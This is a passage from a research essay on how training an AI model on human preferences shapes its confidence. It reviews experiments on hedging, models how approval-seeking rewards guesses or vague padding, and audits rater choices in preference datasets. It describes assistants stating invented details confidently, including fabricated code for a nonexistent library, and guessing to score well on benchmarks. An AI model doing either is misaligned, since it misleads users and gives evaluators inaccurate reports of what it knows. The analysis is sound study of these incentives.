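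The same researchers then ran 12 studies on whether people follow uncertain advice (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*). Most of the 17,615 participants predicted sports results. In a typical study, participants made a prediction, saw a statistical model's prediction, and chose which to submit for a bonus. Some read only that the model's best prediction was 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, adding an interval made people more likely to choose the adviser's prediction, although not every difference was statistically significant.

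Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not seem credible, and an interval shows people when their own guess is unreasonable.

This may not carry over to the bridge. Nobody can know a football score in advance, so even an expert would give a range. But the opening date of a bridge is a settled fact, so a range reveals that the speaker doesn't know it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, describes a principle, proposed by the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. By that standard, an exact prediction of something that can't be calculated makes the speaker less credible, but giving the bridge's exact opening date does not. The intervals in these studies also accompanied a best guess, as in "the 1930s, possibly 1937", rather than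 replacing it, as "the 1930s" would.

### Do people treat an assistant as a speaker?

On Grice's account, listeners draw conclusions from digits because they assume a cooperative speaker chose to include them. If so, digits that nobody chose should have less effect. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) tested this in *The power of precise numbers* by asking 112 people to estimate what a shop had paid for a DVD drive that it sold for $29.75 or $30.

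When the price came from the retailer, participants put the shop's cost an average of $4.70 below the precise price and $8.20 below the round one. Other participants watched a computer program apparently fetch prices from three shops and report the average. They put the cost $8.10 below the precise price and $7.60 below the round one, not a significant difference.

Precision also had to be relevant to affect people's estimates. In a second study, participants read that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth in the league, made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Reading 50.2% instead of 50% raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%, but made no significant difference to their estimates for the player ranked 108th.

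An AI assistant's digits may have more effect than those of the price-fetching program, though both are computer programs. Unlike the retailer, the price-fetching program was reporting an average, which comes out to the cent whether or not the cents matter. An assistant answers the question a user has just asked, in sentences, often in the first person, and it can give either a year or a decade. If it says "1937", users have more reason to think it had grounds for giving the exact year.

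In five studies of AI in marketing, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) also found that people evaluated information from an AI more favourably, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* reports that confidence persuaded people about equally well in computer-mediated and face-to-face discussion, which suggests that listeners judge confidence mostly from words and don't need a voice or a face.

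I therefore expect most users to treat an assistant more like the retailer than like the price-fetching program. Repeating the DVD experiment with a chatbot as a third source would test this.

### Plain statements sound certain

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to an AI's expressions of certainty and uncertainty, then looked for the source of models' overconfidence in their training. Participants played a trivia game with an imaginary AI called Marvin. The questions were about the capitals of countries that few people know, so that players would have to rely on Marvin's wording.

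In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". They decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it used a plain statement or a strengthener such as "I'm certain", and about 10% of the time when it used a hedge. An assistant that says "1937" may therefore get as much reliance as one that says "definitely 1937". Some participants relied on phrases between a hedge and a strengthener, and others didn't.

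New groups of 25 then played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For one group, Marvin was calibrated throughout, with strengtheners on correct answers and hedges on wrong ones. For the other two, it misused markers five times in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated in the last 30:

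| Marvin's early behaviour | Good decisions in the miscalibrated rounds | Good decisions in the later, calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident: five correct answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The group with the calibrated Marvin averaged 97%. Underconfidence did more damage at first, but players recovered from it completely, whereas five overconfident errors still affected decisions many rounds later. Those errors also made players more likely to rely on hedged answers, which they did 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the comparison group, even though every hedged answer was wrong.

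Zhou and colleagues conclude that people struggle to correct their impression of an overconfident model. But the game measured people's decisions rather than their trust, so a low score could come from trusting Marvin too much or too little. The groups were also small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude spammers, which may have removed some who were just confused.

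### Hedges can help even when they are random

Marvin's hedges helped players because they usually marked wrong answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight.

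One group saw no hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

Participants who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw none. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gain came from participants accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers. They were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made them warier of the system as a whole. They also reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, and their gain in accuracy was not statistically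 significant.

This benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. The search engine was no more accurate than chance, and people who never saw its answers did best, at 74.2%. With an assistant that is nearly always right, the same wariness could slow people down and lead them to reject good answers.

### Hedging the right answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. In recorded games, a person who couldn't see the AI's board described puzzle pieces to the AI, which picked them out and placed them. The study's 210 participants took that person's point of view, judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece, and said whether they would accept its move or step in. The AI was right only 36% of the time.

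Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 56.6 | 60% | 50% |
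| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell the AI's right moves from its wrong ones. On average, they thought there was a 78% chance that it had chosen correctly, about twice the true rate. If a listener gave "1937" the same 78%, the guess would be worth 1.21 bits, less than the 1.70 it is worth when the listener discounts it properly. At 78%, "the 1930s" would be worth 1.96 bits. But some listeners may be certain even if the average is 78%, and for them the guess would do harm.

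A precise description helped without making the AI sound less confident. Participants knew which piece the person had asked for, so a more specific message gave them something to check. But someone who asks when a bridge opened usually has nothing to check the date against.

In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell to 34%, from 59% with the description alone. Acceptance of correct moves didn't fall significantly. No real assistant could hedge this way, because it wouldn't have the correct answers to check its own against.

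The fourth version used a method that an assistant could apply. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. Of the moves this flagged, 69% were wrong, which is barely better than chance, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. Acceptance of correct moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Acceptance of wrong moves that the method missed rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Participants distinguished right from wrong moves no better than with the description alone. They responded to both kinds of hedge, but only the kind that accurately marked wrong moves improved their decisions.

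### Relying on an answer, liking it and being right

An answer can change what people rely on, what they like and how often they are right, and these don't always move together. Kim and colleagues measured all three:

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
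| Gave a correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Participants were most accurate when the system hedged in the first person, but they also least wanted to use that version. One participant found it too non-committal to trust. Impersonal hedges did not reduce participants' desire to use the system.

How much people rely on an AI can also change while their stated confidence in its answers stays about the same. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a model's uncertainty, including showing it for each token (a word or piece of a word) and for each relation stated in the answer. People were about equally confident in the model's answers whichever display they saw. But those who saw uncertainty for each token agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their own final answers than those who saw it for each relation.

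Of these three outcomes, preference data directly records only liking. A rater picks the better answer without having to act on it, and nobody checks whether the rater came away with a true belief.

A rater who believes a plain, precise answer will probably also think it's the better one. Accuracy affects the rating when the rater knows the subject, looks up the facts, or has been told to put truth first. But a rater who prefers "1937" to "the 1930s" and never learns the real date doesn't get the feedback that Marvin's players got. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, confident wording makes people seem more credible but backfires when listeners find out how accurate they were.

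These experiments give only a rough idea of what raters will choose. Kim and colleagues asked people about a whole system after eight questions, rather than asking them to compare two answers side by side. Raters may also differ. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants rated their confidence in answers that varied in length and how much uncertainty they expressed. The average correlation between two participants' ratings was about 0.55 in two experiments and 0.34 in a third.

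The 2018 advice studies come closest to a preference comparison, because some participants chose directly between two advisers. If raters react as those participants did, they will mark down "I'm not sure, but 1937" for the words "I'm not sure", but may mark down "the 1930s" or "probably not before 1930" only slightly, or not at all, for being less exact.

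## What a speaker rewarded for approval would say

The cooperative speakers of pragmatic theory try to leave the listener with accurate beliefs. Preference training instead rewards replies that raters choose, and a rater can choose a reply without finding out whether it is true. A simple model shows how much difference this makes. It is only an illustration, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic:

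approval = apparent informativeness − (chance the rater checks) × (chance the claim is false) × penalty

Suppose a rater gives "1937" 1.0 points for apparent informativeness, "the 1930s" 0.6 and "last century" 0.2, and takes off 3 points if they catch a false claim. The assistant has the same beliefs about the bridge as before, so "1937" has a 60% chance of being false, "the 1930s" 20% and "last century" 0%.

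| Chance the rater checks | "1937" | "The 1930s" | "Last century" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.44 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Naming the year earns the most approval on average when the chance that the rater checks is below 1/3. Naming the decade does best between 1/3 and 2/3, and naming the century does best above 2/3. The assistant knows the same amount in every row. The same incentive produces a confident guess, a sensible answer or an evasive one, depending on how often the rater checks.

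The effect of checking on average approval depends on the chance of checking multiplied by the penalty. A rater who checks one answer in ten but takes off 20 points has the same effect as one who checks two in three and takes off 3. It doesn't matter how checking is spread across raters. If a quarter of them always check and the rest never do, average approval is the same as if everyone checked a quarter of the time, and "1937" earns the most approval.

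Some of the gaps in the table are small, but training can widen them. With a 20% chance of checking, the year gets 0.16 more approval than the decade. If approval is the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the year 54% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the ideal solution is a model that answers "1937" 83% of the time.

### When precision stops tracking knowledge

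The model becomes more interesting with bridges that the assistant knows better or worse. Suppose it is 95% sure of the year and 99% sure of the decade for a famous bridge, but only 10% and 30% sure for an obscure one. The reply with the highest approval is then:

| Chance the rater checks | Famous bridge | Our bridge | Obscure bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | year | year | year |
| 50% | year | decade | century |
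| 90% | year | century | century |

The speaker behaves much like a cooperative one only in the middle row, where it becomes less specific as it knows less. In the top row it always names a year, so a user can't tell from how precise the answer is whether the assistant knows the date. In the bottom row it withholds a decade that it is 80% sure of.

For the obscure bridge, the speaker's best reply is an exact guess until the chance that the rater checks reaches about 30%, and an empty answer after that. Giving only the decade is never the best reply. So critics who complain of invented details and critics who complain of evasion could both be describing how an assistant handles things it barely knows, under slightly different raters.

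If nobody ever checks, the formula no longer depends on the speaker's beliefs. "1952" gets as much approval as "1937", even though the speaker thinks it is much less likely to be right.

### What a hedge is worth

The speaker can now add "I think", which lowers approval by 0.1 points but halves the penalty if the claim turns out false. For our bridge, the plain year is the best choice when the chance of checking is below 1/9, "I think 1937" is best between 1/9 and 2/3, and "I think the 1930s" is best above 2/3. The plain decade and the century are never best. So when hedging lowers approval only slightly, a speaker seeking approval has less reason to be vague, because it can keep the exact date and reduce the penalty for being wrong.

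If the penalty for hedging is 0.3 or more, the hedge is never the best choice and the original thresholds apply again. The advice experiments suggest that the penalty depends on wording, since people disliked "I'm not sure" but didn't mind ranges.

Hedges in this model are still informative as long as raters sometimes check whether claims are true. With a 20% chance of checking and a penalty of 0.1 for hedging, saying "I think" increases expected approval only for claims that are less than two-thirds likely to be true. But if raters like hedges for their own sake, as OpenAI suspected of the people who rated InstructGPT, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the speaker should hedge every claim, even those it is certain of.

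### Credit for covering more ground

Raters may also reward a reply for the number of points it makes. Suppose each point after the first adds 0.2, however vague. A reply could say that the bridge opened last century, improved local transport, reflected the engineering of its time, needed regular maintenance, served several communities and became a familiar landmark. If nobody can show that any of this is false, the reply scores 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.2. A bare "1937" scores at most 1.0, even if nobody checks it, so the list of coarse claims scores higher.

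This doesn't explain why the date is missing. "1937" followed by the same five remarks would score 2.0 when nobody checks, and the thresholds between year, decade and century would not change. Credit for coverage therefore explains padding better than it explains a vague answer. However, raters can only compare the replies they are shown, and they would choose a padded reply with no date over a bare date.

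The added points will tend to be imprecise, because a more exact point is more likely to be wrong and earns no more approval. When the question is broad, the whole reply may consist of such points, as in the vague answer about exercise that Bharadwaj and colleagues described.

### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a related argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the argument further and add experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

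They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

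To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is p and the penalty is L, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t and solving for L gives t/(1 − t). With a penalty of 1, a guess scores better on average than "I don't know" only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

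When tested this way on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

A penalty for errors doesn't by itself encourage an assistant to give the decade. That depends on what the grader does with coarse answers. These are the expected scores for our bridge:

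| Reply | Only the exact year counts, no penalty | Only the exact year counts, penalty 3 | Any true date counts, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1937" | 0.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| "The 1930s" | 0 | −3 | 0.2 |
| "Last century" | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an assistant knows the decade of an event but not the year, a grader that accepts only the exact year makes it either guess or decline, and the user never hears the decade. Treating "the 1930s" as a non-answer rather than an error raises its score to zero, which still gives the assistant no reason to say it instead of declining. But a grader that gives full marks to any true date rewards "last century" as much as "the 1930s". To favour the decade, a grader has to penalize errors and give more credit for more specific answers.

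*Why Language Models Hallucinate* comes close to this in saying that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. With t at 75%, that response is "the 1930s". Goldsmith and colleagues proposed much the same rule for people. The paper's scoring scheme doesn't implement the rule, however, because it covers only correct answers, errors and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues describe this as a deliberate simplification and note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out dubious details.

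The grading argument also doesn't apply directly to preference training. An exam grader checks every answer but doesn't penalize errors, whereas a rater may never check at all. Guessing carries little risk in either case, but the grader still rewards the guess most likely to be right, while a rater who never checks has no reason to prefer "1937" to "1952".

WildBench, one of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, is closer to preference training. AI judges grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A judge that follows these instructions could score an invented date above "I don't know".

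An assistant's overconfidence doesn't necessarily come from its raters. Later training on tasks with checkable answers can also encourage guessing, since developers usually reward only correctness. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), this often worsens calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects, because the reward doesn't penalize guessing.

### The case for apparent knowledge

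The view that preference training produces overconfidence is strongest if raters rarely check answers. *The Polite Liar* describes asking a coding assistant for a function that used FastJSON, a Python library the questioner had made up. The assistant wrote plausible code and added that the library was much faster than the standard one. A rater who read the answer without running the code would find it complete and fluent, and would have no reason to mark it down.

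*The Polite Liar* compares such answers to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter only needs to make the right impression. In the approval model, this is the case where nobody checks and the probability of error no longer affects the reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar claim that if a reward model favours verbosity and confidence over accuracy, training shifts the model toward detailed fabrications. Whether reward models have this bias has to be measured.

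The argument is stronger if mistakes are easier to catch on some topics than others. Raters will catch mistakes most easily about famous bridges, which the assistant already knows about, and least easily about obscure ones. The penalty for mistakes is then weakest where the assistant is most likely to make them. OpenAI's instruction to skip unfamiliar questions may have kept some of these comparisons out of InstructGPT's training data, but removing bad evidence doesn't teach the assistant what to do when such a question comes up.

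*The Polite Liar* goes too far in treating the reward as wholly independent of truth. Even a 10% chance that the answer is checked makes the assistant's best guess more rewarding than a random date. The paper's opening example is also not a very good example of false precision. An assistant with no access to shipping data tells a customer that a package should arrive within three to five business days, "based on typical shipping times". That estimate is a range and comes with a qualification, so the problem is that the assistant knows nothing about this particular package.

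### The case for claims that can't be wrong

The opposing view is strongest when raters do check, or when they severely punish the errors they find. Even the strictest rater gives "last century" an approval of 0.2, while the expected approval for "1937" keeps falling as the penalty rises. Some vague claims are also harder to check. Anyone with the right records can test "1937", but it isn't clear what would count against the statement that a bridge served its community.

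Experiments provide good evidence that people become less precise when they have something to gain from it. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender saw the share of red balls in a box and told a receiver how likely a red draw was. The sender prepared one message with an exact percentage and another with a phrase such as "improbable" or "almost certain", then said which they preferred to send. Senders sometimes earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate, and sometimes if it was high, or low, regardless of the truth.

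Senders preferred words 14% of the time when they were paid for accuracy. Paying them to push the estimate up or down raised this by 25 percentage points. Other senders chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range, and the same change in incentives raised their use of ranges by 30 percentage points, from 22%. Since a range is also numerical, senders seem to be drawn to imprecision rather than to words as such.

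Thaler and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57%, "60 percent" is false, but "between 55 and 65 percent" is true and still nudges the receiver's estimate upward. When senders were paid for high estimates, 26% of their percentages overstated the truth by more than three points, compared with 49% of their verbal messages. In a second experiment, 145 academic researchers reported the results of real studies to government policymakers. The researchers chose words 13% of the time when they were paid for accuracy and 41% when they earned more for making an effect seem large.

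When senders were paid to persuade, receivers' estimates were off by an average of 26 points after a verbal message and 13 points after a percentage. Telling receivers about the sender's incentives made little difference.

But these senders knew the answer and were deliberately obscuring it, whereas the assistant in our example doesn't know the year. And nobody punished them for false messages, so they seem to have chosen vague messages over false numbers because they disliked lying. An assistant might pick up this habit from human writing, but preference training would reinforce it only if raters penalized precise errors.

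However, the receivers called 72% of the numerical messages "very informative", but only 17% of the verbal ones. If preference raters react the same way, a speaker seeking their approval should use numbers unless it expects them to catch its mistakes.

### Predictions

The two cases differ mainly in how often raters catch errors and how heavily they penalize them, which preference data can help settle. The most direct test is whether raters prefer an answer with a wrong exact date to one with the correct decade. In the approval model, they prefer the wrong date only if they catch fewer than about 13% of such errors. If raters often prefer wrong dates in real data, they are either missing the errors or not penalizing them much.

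Raters who know the subject or can look up the facts should also choose less specific answers more often than other raters, at least when the exact answer is doubtful. If both groups choose the same way, their choices don't depend on checking. They may prefer a certain level of detail, or wording that resembles familiar text.

Researchers can test the effect of hedges by adding "I think" to true claims and to false ones. If the phrase softens the penalty for errors, it should reduce approval less for false claims than for true ones, or even increase approval for false claims. An equal drop for both would mean that raters are reacting to the style of the hedge.

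If answers get credit for coverage, adding vague but true points should raise an answer's score, and making those points more specific should add little. If specific points score much higher than vague ones, the number of points can't explain why vague answers are attractive.

The model also predicts that, on questions the base model probably can't answer, training will make both exact answers and errors more common if raters rarely check. If raters check often, empty answers and refusals should become more common, while answers to well-known questions stay precise. Testing this requires comparing the assistant with its base model, because the base model may already have picked up people's habit of answering too precisely.

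## What human raters chose in preference datasets

Preference datasets record which answer a rater chose, but usually not why. To audit a dataset, researchers pick a trait such as confidence, label which answer in each pair shows more of it, and count how often raters chose that answer. If the trait were unrelated to the choice, raters would choose that answer about half the time.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, audited three datasets for 40 traits. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the labelling. For each trait, it picked the answer that showed it more, or reported that the trait didn't separate the two. The researchers combine the results into a measure they call strength:

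strength = Cohen's kappa × share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here is 50%, so kappa is 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of the time raters chose the answer with more of the trait. Kappa is 1 if they always chose that answer, 0 if they chose it half the time, and −1 if they never did.

### Confidence, length and evasion in Chatbot Arena

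On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. Findeis and colleagues took 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. The third column below converts their kappas back into percentages:

| Answer that... | Pairs where the answers differ | How often raters chose it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | +0.16 |
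| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | +0.11 |
| gives more examples | 42% | 62% | +0.10 |
| makes more confident statements | 43% | 62% | +0.10 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 |

Voters tended to favor confident answers and disfavor ones that admitted uncertainty, as the overconfidence account predicts. They also rejected evasive answers, which is evidence against the idea that raters reward evasion, at least when it is obvious. But an answer can be vague without sounding evasive. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' vague answer about exercise sounds direct and helpful, and none of the 40 traits would single it out.

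Strength can understate voters' dislike of a behavior when few pairs contain it, as with refusals. Refusing and admitting uncertainty both have a strength of −0.05, but voters chose the refusing answer only about one time in eight and the more uncertain answer about two times in five.

A 62% preference for confidence is modest, but it could still matter after training. In the earlier calculation, with β at 0.1, a 60% preference became 98%. That calculation assumed the two answers differed in only one respect, but these pairs differ in many.

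### Other raters, other topics

The other two datasets are MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs on a broad mix of requests, and PRISM, with about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics. These are again the percentages of the time that raters chose the answer with more of the trait:

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| Examples | 62% | 75% | 70% |
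| Confident statements | 62% | 65% | 61% |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| Avoidant tone | 17% | 49% | 41% |
| Refusal | 13% | 59% | 34% |

Of all 40 traits, confidence had the most consistent kappa across the three datasets. Raters penalized admissions of uncertainty in Chatbot Arena but hardly did so elsewhere. Apparently, raters can like confident statements without disliking admissions of doubt, perhaps because an answer can contain both.

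In MultiPref, where two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair, experts favored longer answers slightly less than the other judges did. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert choices, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert choices, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. This means experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and the AI judge even more so, may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

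Expertise therefore weakened the preference for long answers only slightly, and confidence wasn't among the five traits on which the groups differed most. If experts caught many more errors and marked answers down for them, the gap would probably be larger, unless few of the pairs contained errors that took expertise to spot.

### Letting the traits come from the data

An audit that checks a fixed list of traits can't find preferences outside that list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) derived the traits from the data instead. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the answers' content, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few recurring components, called features. Each dataset had 32 features, of which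 about four were active in a typical pair.

The researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and asked it to briefly describe the feature. GPT-5 mini then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't match the feature's activity. They then estimated how much more often an answer won when it had the feature than when the other answer did, holding the difference in length constant. This estimate is on the same scale as kappa, apart from the length adjustment, so a kappa of −0.18 corresponds to a gap of −18 percentage points.

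These are the features closest to hedging, directness, detail and refusal in the seven datasets, with the gap in points:

| Dataset | Hedging | Directness | Detail | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | cautious, noncommittal framing: −21 | answering without clarifying questions: −3 | structured detail with examples: +3 | refusing: −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | uncertainty or deflection: −14 | advice instead of clarifying questions: +7 | specific, actionable details: +6 | complying with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
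| PRISM | uncertainty instead of an answer: −10 | definitive opinions: −8 | several informative sentences instead of a refusal or brief reply: +44 | declining to give opinions: −14 |
| Community Alignment (values-guided conversations) | "it depends on you": +1 | concrete, practical suggestions: +36 | reflections instead of practical details: −25 | none found |
| Reddit (upvoted comments) | none found | definitive answer: +8 | leaving out measurements, exact data and links: +7 | none found |
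| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | tentative language: +3 | definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing: +9 | brief reply without explanation: −28 | fulfilling harmful requests: −34 |
| Tulu 3 (a mixture for training open models) | none found | direct, substantive answer: +41 | short, minimal reply: −34 | fulfilling requests that break content rules: +10 |

Many of the smaller gaps could be chance. In the Chatbot Arena data, only seven of 22 described features had a statistically significant effect.

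Uncertain answers lost by 10 to 21 points in three datasets, but this doesn't clearly show that raters punish hedging, because the HH-RLHF and PRISM descriptions combine doubt with a failure to answer. The PRISM feature, for example, is "expresses uncertainty instead of answering", so "I think 1937", which does both, might not activate it. The effect was close to zero where the description doesn't imply a missing answer, as with tentative language in PKU-SafeRLHF or "it depends on you" in Community Alignment. This fits the advice experiments, in which people disliked "I'm not sure" but accepted ranges and probabilities.

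Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn from these choices never to express uncertainty, although raters may have wanted an answer only where one was possible.

Raters in PRISM disliked both answers that asserted definitive opinions and answers that declined to take any position, the second kind more than the first. On questions such as abortion, they seem to have wanted balanced answers that engaged with the issue. These results reflect PRISM's subject matter, so we can't infer from them what raters would want when asking a factual question, such as when a bridge was built.

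The refusal results also need careful interpretation because the feature doesn't distinguish between assistants that decline toxic or sexual requests and those that decline because they don't know the answer. In the Chatbot Arena pairs that activated the feature most strongly, the researchers found assistants declining toxic or sexual requests and voters choosing the model that complied.

The features also leave much of the raters' choices unexplained. On average, predictions based on the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. For HH-RLHF the figure was only 30%, so most of the predictable part of those choices depended on something the features didn't represent.

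### Do raters prefer confidence or correctness?

A more basic limitation is that Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, though they generally kept ambiguous cases. The 2026 version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues) explains that correctness may dominate raters' choices when a question has a correct answer, and that embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. The filter makes sense for studying taste, but it was meant to remove questions like our bridge question.

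*Feedback Forensics* kept factual questions, which makes it hard to tell whether raters preferred confidence or accuracy. A better model may write answers that are both more accurate and more confident, so raters who cared only about accuracy would seem to prefer confidence. In the Chatbot Arena data, the answer that Gemini labelled more correct also tended to be more confident, be longer and include more examples. Findeis and colleagues note that Gemini's own biases may exaggerate this overlap. Separating the two preferences would require looking at pairs in which the more confident answer is the wrong one.

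An earlier paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), tested whether raters notice errors in confident answers. Language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also annotated a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

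Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers flagged errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. They flagged only about one-eleventh as many assertive answers as the researchers did, even though they had been told to look things up. In the approval model, a wrong exact date earns more approval than the correct decade when raters catch fewer than about 13% of such errors. The penalty in that model was invented, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers shows that catch rates this low are realistic.

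The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased. Their instruction also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors. The share of refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%. The experiment therefore shows how raters respond to answers that make fewer claims and express more doubt, but it can't isolate the effect of adding "I think" to an otherwise identical answer.

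The same applies to the ratings of overall quality, which came from other crowdworkers. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest ratings. But some of the cautious answers were also less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. The raters who scored assertiveness also had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a persuasive answer will usually seem good. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to determine whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or quality raised the assertiveness ratings.

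In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other type of error tested, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may care little about facts, or they may care but miss the mistakes. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the small effect of factual errors, given how many errors crowdworkers missed. Either explanation would give an assistant the same incentive to guess.

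### An early look at trained models

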